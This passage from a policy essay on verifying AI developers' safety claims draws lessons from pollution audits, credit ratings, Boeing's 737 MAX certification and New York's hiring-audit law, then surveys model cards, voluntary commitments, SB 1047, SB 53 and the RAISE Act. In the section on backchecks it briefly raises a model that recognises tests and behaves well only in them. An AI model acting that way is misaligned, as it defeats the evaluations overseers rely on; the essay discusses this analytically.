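- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the backchecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

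Late in the second year, the colleges also backchecked some plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare reported with actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, the auditors' readings looked suspicious even before the comparison. For airborne particles, 73% of them fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, where a plant passes without looking implausibly clean. Only 19% of backcheck readings fell in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, while the backchecks found 59%. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. That makes sense if auditors were inventing numbers, since writing down a narrow pass is cheaper than measuring.

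Across all the pollutants, the estimates of Duflo and colleagues imply the following:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Backcheck readings within the limit | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. But for airborne particles, 39% of the auditors' readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of backchecks.

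Bayes' rule can turn these figures into a measure of how much an auditor's word was worth. Assume for simplicity that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. The chance that a reading reported as compliant really was compliant is then

$$\frac{55.7}{84.5} \approx 0.66 \text{ under the old system and } \frac{61.5}{66.9} \approx 0.92 \text{ under the new one.}$$

An old-style audit therefore raised a reader's confidence only from 56% to 66%. These results are close to the 65% and 94% in the invented example of AI developers, so that example did not exaggerate how unreliable unchecked attestations can be.

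Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system than at one under the old system, so the new system did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

### Cleaner plants, and a package nobody can take apart

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimate for air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for much of the average difference. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had evidence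 that those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an honest report, were the ones that cleaned up. The regulator issued a closure warning or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by more than ten times, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over. Better information changed behaviour only where somebody was likely to act on it, and the same would presumably be true of AI developers.

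The experiment can't show which parts of the new system mattered. Every plant under it got random assignment, central payment and backchecks together, because the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another:

- If auditors get a higher fee but no backchecks, they can keep the money and still invent the readings.
- If they face backchecks but plants still choose them, a reputation for leniency remains good for business.
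- If someone else assigns them but the fee is too low, they can't afford to do the work.

The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it began a year later. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, while reports under the old system stayed flat. This suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise it separately, so something else could have changed at the same time.

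Another reason for caution is that around 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the dirtiest plants may have been the least likely to submit one. The researchers reweighted the data to account for this and got similar results, but they could adjust only for differences they could observe. Two years is also too short to find out whether auditors and backcheckers would eventually collude. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they warn that these numbers depend on strong assumptions.

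### Shopping for a lenient rater

Plants under the old system could look for an auditor who would give them the report they wanted, a practice known as auditor shopping. The option to switch can distort reports even if plants rarely use it, because auditors have a reason to go easy on clients who could leave.

Shopping can mislead people even when every auditor is honest. Suppose a product deserves to fail, and each auditor has a 10% chance of passing it by mistake. If the company privately approaches five auditors, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes only a favourable result, it has a

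$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

chance of getting a pass. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp argued in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) that the problem is worse for complex products, because honest raters disagree about them more. AI systems leave plenty of room for disagreement.

Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, became the best-known example. Investors paid for the ratings until about 1970, when the agencies started charging the borrowers instead, perhaps because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

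Before the 2008 crisis, banks packaged loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. According to Scholl in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, if an employee at one agency thought a security did not deserve the top AAA rating, the bank would go to a more compliant competitor. A strict agency lost market share immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened an agency's survival. Government recognition of the agencies did not prevent this.

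Scholl is arguing against a proposal to license private AI auditors, so he has a reason to pick a damning example. But two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite found similar problems. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at one rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt packages more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued ratings, and the difference between their assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

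Some buyers may not have wanted strict ratings either. Banks could often hold less capital against highly rated securities, so generous ratings suited both them and the sellers. The Abacus investments that IKB bought from Goldman Sachs had AAA ratings. Someone buying an AI system might similarly prefer a lenient certificate if they mainly need a document to show their insurer.

In 2008 New York's Attorney General, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required upfront payment for ratings. An agency could then earn a fee even if the bank disliked its conclusion. But the bank could still take its next deal to another agency, a weakness that random assignment removed in Gujarat. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to study having someone other than the bank assign raters to complex securities, but the SEC never adopted such a system.

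### When Boeing's employees worked for the regulator

A regulator can avoid hired auditors by certifying products itself, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does with American aircraft, but federal law allows the FAA to delegate much of the work. In 2009 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization programme to standardise its oversight of the manufacturers and others who do this work, according to Aviation and Airport Development Law's *DOT Inspector General Finds Challenges in Achievement of FAA's Safety Mission* (2019). At Boeing, the people who checked designs on the FAA's behalf were Boeing employees, called "authorized representatives".

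In ISO/IEC's terms these Boeing employees were a first party, but the government issued the certificate. Airlines and passengers therefore relied on what looked like an official check without knowing how much of it Boeing had done.

In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX as an amended version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines, which made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

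The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the committee's Democratic staff, describes several things that the FAA did not learn in time:

- In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
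- In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. An authorized representative agreed, and the committee has no evidence that the FAA heard about that either.
- In 2016 an authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data. Both contributed to the crashes. The representative did not tell the FAA.
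- In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign until after the first crash.

Other inquiries also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the system until after the first crash. An international panel blamed the FAA's "limited involvement" and inadequate awareness of what MCAS did, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The panel also found that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the system, according to PBS's *Regulators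 fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019).

The watchdog noted that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepted that Boeing had no duty to share the ten-second test result. An attestation that Boeing had followed the process could have been true and still have given passengers very little information about whether the plane was safe.

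Part of the problem was the FAA's guidance, which the DOT Office of Inspector General found did not adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft models. If a new model requires more testing than an update, a company has a reason to call its product an update. AI developers, who release new versions often, would have the same incentive under any rule that required full testing only for new models.

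The authorized representatives were also in a difficult position because they were supposed to represent the FAA but worked for Boeing. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not give the representatives enough independence. The FAA accepted all 14 of the office's recommendations, but in a later report on aircraft production, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the FAA still had difficulty dealing with allegations of undue pressure at Boeing.

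Giving all the work back to government employees might not have solved the problem. House investigators found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's own technical experts and sided with Boeing. The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, found that even after two crashes, while the industry was watching the FAA recertify the MAX, Boeing had inappropriately influenced the agency's simulator tests of pilot reaction times.

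### One experiment and two failures

The Gujarat experiment provides the strongest evidence about cause and effect. Plants were chosen at random for the new system, so the system is the best explanation for the auditors' more honest reporting. The colleges also rechecked plants whether or not anything had gone wrong there, so the researchers could estimate how often auditors misreported. But the experiment covered only one state, mostly one industry, and a kind of pollution that a second person could measure again ten days later.

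Backchecks may work less well for AI. Gujarat's factories could prepare for an audit because they knew its date, but they could not prepare for an unannounced backcheck. If a model recognises tests and behaves well in all of them, a second evaluator will get the same reassuring result as the first. The second evaluator could still catch a developer who made up the scores, by rerunning the test on the same version of the model.

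House investigators examined Boeing because two of its planes had crashed. They obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records, far more detail than any survey of aircraft makers could provide, and used them to reconstruct who knew what. Nobody has examined a comparable set of aircraft that did not crash, so it is impossible to say whether authorized representatives often keep bad news from the FAA or whether the MAX was unusual. The case does show that delegation can fail even when everyone follows the official process, and it suggests a duty to pass on alarming test results as a remedy.

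The research on credit ratings compares many ratings, so it is stronger evidence than a single disaster. But issuers chose their agencies instead of being assigned them at random, so differences between agencies could have causes other than who paid.

None of this gives a failure rate for AI attestations. To estimate one, someone would have to repeat the tests behind a random sample of attestations, including those for systems that have caused no trouble.

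## 2018 to 2024: from voluntary documents to proposed sworn statements

In 2018 outsiders usually couldn't repeat an AI developer's tests, because developers had no agreed way to record what they had tested. That October Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed one in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model. It lists the model's developer, version, date and intended uses, and breaks test results down by group. One example in the paper, for a smile detector, gives separate error rates for older and younger men and women, so that an average doesn't hide a high rate for one group.

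Mitchell and colleagues admitted that a model card is only as reliable as the person who writes it, and saw outside audits as a useful complement. Cards caught on much faster than audits did. Hugging Face encourages people who upload a model to include one, and the big developers expanded the idea into the system card. But writers choose what to fill in. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues examined about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face and found that developers completed the training section most reliably and often skipped the sections on evaluation and limitations. Voluntary cards also have no deadline. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later.

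In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and several dozen co-authors urged developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning statements precise enough for evidence to count against them. A promise to use customers' data only under a published protocol qualifies if somebody can see the logs, but a promise to take safety seriously is too vague. They proposed ten ways to produce such evidence, including third-party audits, better records of how developers build a system, payments for people who find safety flaws, and red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses.

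Red-teaming became routine at the largest developers within a few years, but auditing did not. The 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues is largely a detailed plan for auditing, one of the items on the 2020 list. Its co-authors include staff of UL Solutions, which has long tested ordinary products.

### Eight promises to the White House

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and publicly report each system's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. The commitments did not specify a test result that should stop a release. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in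 July 2024.

The threshold for which models the promises covered changed between the first two rounds. The July version covered models more powerful than GPT-4 and the industry's other best models at the time. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced model. This threshold rises as the company's models improve, so it doesn't go out of date as a fixed number can. However, it excludes any new model slightly weaker than the company's best, no matter how dangerous that best model already was.

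*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the eight promises, based on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming across all the risks listed in the commitments. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy of the model, and eleven scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this promise as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but their individual scores fit 17%. Three companies met two of the three criteria and two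 met one, which makes 8 points out of a possible 48.

These scores measure published evidence, so a company's actual conduct could be better or worse than its score. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate evidence, and seven of the eight promises did not require companies to publish any. Security teams have good reasons not to disclose how they protect model weights. But some companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images even though they made no models that generate either. The two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of the 480 individual scores, and they attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the promises.

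The study can't show whether the promises changed anything, since it did not score what the companies were doing before July 2023. The White House had also created no way to monitor the promises. The commitments formally remained in place after the Biden administration ended. They were supposed to last until regulation covered the same issues, and Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid them when President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

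At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies went further and promised to publish frameworks describing how they would handle severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve resulting frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low, which is not surprising for such a young field. More seriously, the paper found that vague wording often makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. By the standard of the 2020 report, those commitments aren't verifiable claims. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the laboratories' voluntary commitments as "failing" on four of six dimensions of governance, and notes that there is no forum in which the laboratories have to justify a safety decision.

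### Investors make a pledge of their own

The White House promises were mainly about release. In November 2023, Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL), a non-profit coalition of investors and technology executives, tried to tie safety testing to outside investment. It launched a set of commitments in San Francisco alongside Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. Thirty-five investment firms signed, including General Catalyst, Bain Capital and Lux Capital, according to Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023). Raimondo argued that promises from the biggest AI companies were not enough, as Government Technology's *Tech leaders release AI safety principles with federal backing* reports.

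The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development in Absence of Regulatory Guidance* lists five commitments: internal governance, transparency, forecasting risks and benefits, testing for product safety, and continuing improvement. RIL also published a longer protocol explaining how a startup might carry them out, with suggestions for running safety tests.

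An earlier description of the plan was firmer. Six weeks before the launch, *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage “responsible” AI use* (Confino, 2023) reported that signatories would agree to disclose safety evaluations, submit to regular audits and carry out the improvements. By launch day the promise was to "audit and test to ensure product safety", which does not specify who does the audit or who sees the result. RIL may have softened the text in between, or the first description may have been imprecise.

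Investors had the means to enforce something stricter. A fund can refuse to invest until it has seen the test results. It can also require the company to state in the investment contract that it ran certain tests, which makes a false statement a breach of contract. Even without such a clause, Rule 10b-5 applies to statements a founder makes to investors in order to sell shares.

The pledge didn't require any of this and was not binding. InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* reports that enforcement was up to the investors and startups. RIL's director, Gaurab Bansal, hoped founders would hold investors to their word and vice versa. The draft described in Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* asked firms only to consider the commitments during due diligence and to encourage the companies they owned shares in to do the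 same. A single venture firm rarely controls those companies, although several together may hold a majority. The organisers also wanted to head off regulation that might reduce investment returns.

A firm that insists on safety tests before investing might lose a popular deal to one that doesn't, and after investing it has a stake in good results. The launch coverage in InvestmentNews mentions no deadline for signatories to report on their progress and nobody who would check. A researcher would need to know which investments these firms turned down over a failed or missing test to score them as Wang and colleagues scored the AI companies, but venture firms seldom publicise the deals they reject.

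### What New York's audit law produced

New York City made bias audits compulsory for some hiring tools through Local Law 144, which its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced since 5 July 2023. According to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless they have had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify job candidates that it uses such a tool. The one-year limit is a crude trigger for re-testing because it depends on the calendar, so a vendor's update the day after an audit does not obviously require another.

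The auditor must be independent of the employer, and the main thing the auditor calculates is an impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{share of a group that the tool selects}}{\text{share of the most-selected group that it selects}}$$

If a tool puts through 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so employers can comply even if the ratio they publish is very low.

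*Null Compliance* (2024) reports on a search of 391 employers' websites and job listings by 155 Cornell University students in October and November 2023. The students searched as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

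The data can't establish that 95% broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have posted the report where it was hard to find, or might have decided that the law did not apply. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count only the employers that comply. The sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers such as warehouses or restaurants.

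Employers have a lot of room to decide that they are exempt. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. Two employers can therefore use the same software but have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 claimed that the law did not apply to them.

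The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports fell below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that threshold. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then, on their lawyers' advice, didn't publish it. That advice may have been financially sound, since the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more.

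Employers with bad results can pass for employers that have none to publish, as in Dye's model of disclosure. Compulsory disclosure was supposed to prevent this, but employers can still do it if the law lets them decide whether it applies to them.

Even published audits are hard to compare. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors could also leave out any racial group that made up less than 2% of the data, and the reports in the Cornell study omitted 20% of their impact ratios for this reason.

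The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's reviewers examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The city also waited for complaints instead of looking for offenders, but 75% of the reviewers' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes one call in which an operator told the supposed victim to complain to the employer.

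The department's passivity doesn't seem to be due to a lack of legal power. According to the Cornell study, the law gave the department no authority to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller later concluded that it could and rarely did. The department cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it declined to find out why it received so few complaints or to look into all the potential violations the state had found.

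This may be changing. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has run the department since early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes the department's new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and a policy statement warning employers and others about harmful uses of algorithms. It also lists the audit law among the department's tools. The department's biggest settlement this year, $131.5 million from DoorDash, was over delivery workers' pay.

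### A duty to report to Washington

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave some of the White House promises a legal basis. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies developing the most powerful models, or planning to, would have to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans and security, who held the model weights, and how the models had performed in red-team tests.

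Until the department set its own criteria, the duty covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train, or $10^{23}$ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The lower threshold reflected a fear that a fairly small biological model could help someone design a pathogen.

The order did not require a company to pass the tests or wait for permission before release. The reports went to the government, not the public, so customers and investors would have learned about a bad result only if officials acted on it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, which would have provided much more current information than an annual audit. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

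### SB 1047 and the officer who would have signed

California's legislature went further in August 2024 when it passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, at a computing cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, the developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or help cause a "critical harm". *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) summarises this as harm involving mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

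Each year the developer would also have sent the state's Attorney General a statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement would have covered three things:

- The critical harms that the model might cause, and how serious they could be.
- The risk that the developer could follow its safety plan and still fail to prevent them.
- How the signatory had verified compliance, including the documents they had read, the tests somebody had run, and any outsiders they had relied on.

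The last item improves on the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate, because an officer who has listed the test reports they read would find it harder to claim ignorance than Richard Scrushy did.

Earlier drafts would have required the officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Legislators dropped this in August 2024, after the industry objected, and left enforcement to civil lawsuits. Even an honest officer might reasonably have hesitated to swear that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because the tests for this are so immature.

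The first statement was due within 30 days after release, so early users would not have had it. From 2026 the bill also required a yearly audit by an outside auditor, who would have had access to unredacted documents and signed the results. The developer would have published a redacted version of the report and given the Attorney General access to the full version. But the developer would have chosen and paid the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system.

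Supporters of the bill, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, saw it as a modest requirement because the companies had already publicly promised to test for these dangers, and the bill would have made those promises enforceable. After the August amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it wasn't certain.

OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that rules for the most advanced models should come from the federal government. Other critics worried that developers who publish their model weights might be held responsible for harm even though they can't withdraw the copies or control how others modify them.

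Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their cost and size, whether or not they were used in risky settings. He also argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. This is a fair criticism of the threshold but a weak argument against the signed statement, which would work with a different threshold. California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025.

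### Why a fixed compute threshold ages

Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $r$ each year. What took $10^{26}$ operations when the law passed will then take

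$$C(t) = \frac{10^{26}}{r^{t}}$$

operations $t$ years later. If $r = 3$, the figure after two years is

$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^2} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25}.$$

A developer could build an equally capable model with about a ninth of the compute and have no duties under the rule. The EU's lower threshold of $10^{25}$ would still cover that model, but only for about another month.

Nobody knows $r$ very precisely. Anson Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold fall each year. Their 95% confidence interval ran from about five months to 14, and this makes a large difference after two years:

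| Time for required compute to halve | Fall per year | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | $3.0 \times 10^{25}$ |
| About 7.6 months | 3-fold | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ |

The estimate also measures how well models predict text, and a dangerous skill such as hacking might get cheaper at a different rate.

Meanwhile, growing budgets push more developers over the threshold. A developer whose largest model took $10^{25}$ operations to train will cross $10^{26}$ in about 20 months if it quadruples its compute every year. By then the leaders may be far ahead, and the regulator will have to spend time on companies that lawmakers didn't have in mind when they passed the law.

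These two problems call for opposite corrections. If the law is meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger, the threshold should fall as methods improve, to $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ after two years in the example. If it is meant to cover only the leading models, the threshold should rise with their budgets. At fourfold growth a year, it would reach $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ in the same two years, almost 150 times the first figure. Updating the threshold more often won't fix it unless the legislature has decided which models the law should cover.

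SB 1047 was drafted with this problem in mind. The $100 million test was added partly to keep smaller developers out, and a state agency would have reset the compute figure from 2027. But a cost test can also exclude models that should be covered. If the price of an operation fell by 30% a year, a training run that cost $120 million when the bill passed would cost $84 million a year later and fall below the threshold, although the model would be the same.

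Ball and Ramakrishnan add that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first versions of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers and performs better with more time. A smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly used too little compute for SB 1047 to cover it. An audit of such a model would also need to state how much time the model was given during the tests.

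Counting the operations is also difficult. Developers often use one model to generate training data for another, and it is unclear whether the first model's work counts. It is also unclear how to treat a training run that crashes and resumes from an earlier point, or a model that keeps learning after release. If states answer these questions differently, a developer could have duties for a model in one state and none for the same model in another. Developers would also have a reason to count in whichever way keeps them just under the threshold.

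### Covering the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate large developers than particular models. For example, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. A company's spending changes more slowly than its models do, and legislators can follow it without understanding how AI training works.

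They considered basing the threshold directly on dangerous abilities, but that would give developers a reason not to test for them. A company could avoid a rule about deceptive models by never testing whether its model can deceive people.

Their stronger argument is about what happens after an attestation is signed. They compare drugs, which American law regulates product by product, with banking, where it mostly regulates the institution. Once a manufacturer has shipped a pill, its later conduct usually can't make the pill more dangerous, but a bank's failure can make a sound financial product risky overnight. AI systems seem more like the financial product, because a developer can update the model, loosen its safeguards or let someone steal the weights, and any of these can undermine a test result that was correct when somebody attested to it.

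Company-level coverage also suits investors, because an officer could attest that the company tests each new model, protects its weights and investigates warning signs. The company would need to update the statement when those practices changed, but not necessarily for every new version of a model. Company-level coverage would also have given a regulator authority over tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI released anything.

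However, the company approach misses a small developer with a dangerous model, which was also Newsom's complaint about SB 1047. A startup could train a model on the outputs of a much larger one, or remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, for far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it an advantage that startups would escape the burden, but concede that legislators may sometimes need to change the trigger. The history of the accredited investor thresholds suggests that legislators might not do so.

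## 2025: laws that make developers answerable for what they publish

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The new law sets one threshold for the model and another for the company. Like New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules for the most powerful models, it relies heavily on a safety framework that the developer writes itself.

### California's SB 53

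The law, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), creates two classes of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, including any later training the developer adds. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

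SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that describes how it manages "catastrophic risk", follow that framework, and review it every year. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model would also have to give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The law therefore does not cover a false claim that a chatbot responds well to suicidal users.

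The framework must address ten topics, including how the developer recognises dangerous capabilities, how test results affect its decision to release a model, how it uses outside testers, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The law does not prescribe a test or a pass mark.

A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers need only include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large ones must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. A developer that used no outside evaluators can apparently comply by saying so.

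Customers and investors see much less about models that a developer uses only internally. Large developers send summaries of their risk assessments of these models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban covers a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception makes SB 53 more lenient than section 11 of the Securities Act, under which a company can be liable for an honest mistake. But the state can act under SB 53 even if nobody bought anything or lost money, so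 it can act on behalf of bystanders whom securities law leaves out.

SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies to false statements, missing documents, unreported incidents and failures to follow the framework, but the clause mentions only large frontier developers. A start-up that trains a huge model before it has much revenue must publish a basic report and must not lie about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no fine for breaking either rule.

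The full test records stay with the company, so the Attorney General would often need an insider's help to discover a violation. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give those employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most kinds of incident it lists involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 did not trigger the law's disclosure rules. In August, OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation.

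In July 2025, a committee of the California State Assembly described an earlier version of SB 53 that would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The law that Newsom signed does not include it.

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, as National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) notes.

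### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed those changes in March 2026. They replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's law. The compute and revenue thresholds, the topics of the framework, the transparency report and the bans on false statements are essentially the same.

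According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version has lower fines than the original proposal and leaves out the outside audits and whistleblower protections that earlier drafts contained. New York is stricter than California in several other ways:

- The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. California's law doesn't include those words.
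- Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.
- The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, only the Attorney General can sue for it, and only against large developers.
- Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and pay a share of the office's costs.
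- The office can write rules that require further reports or publications, so New York could tighten the law without a new vote in the legislature.

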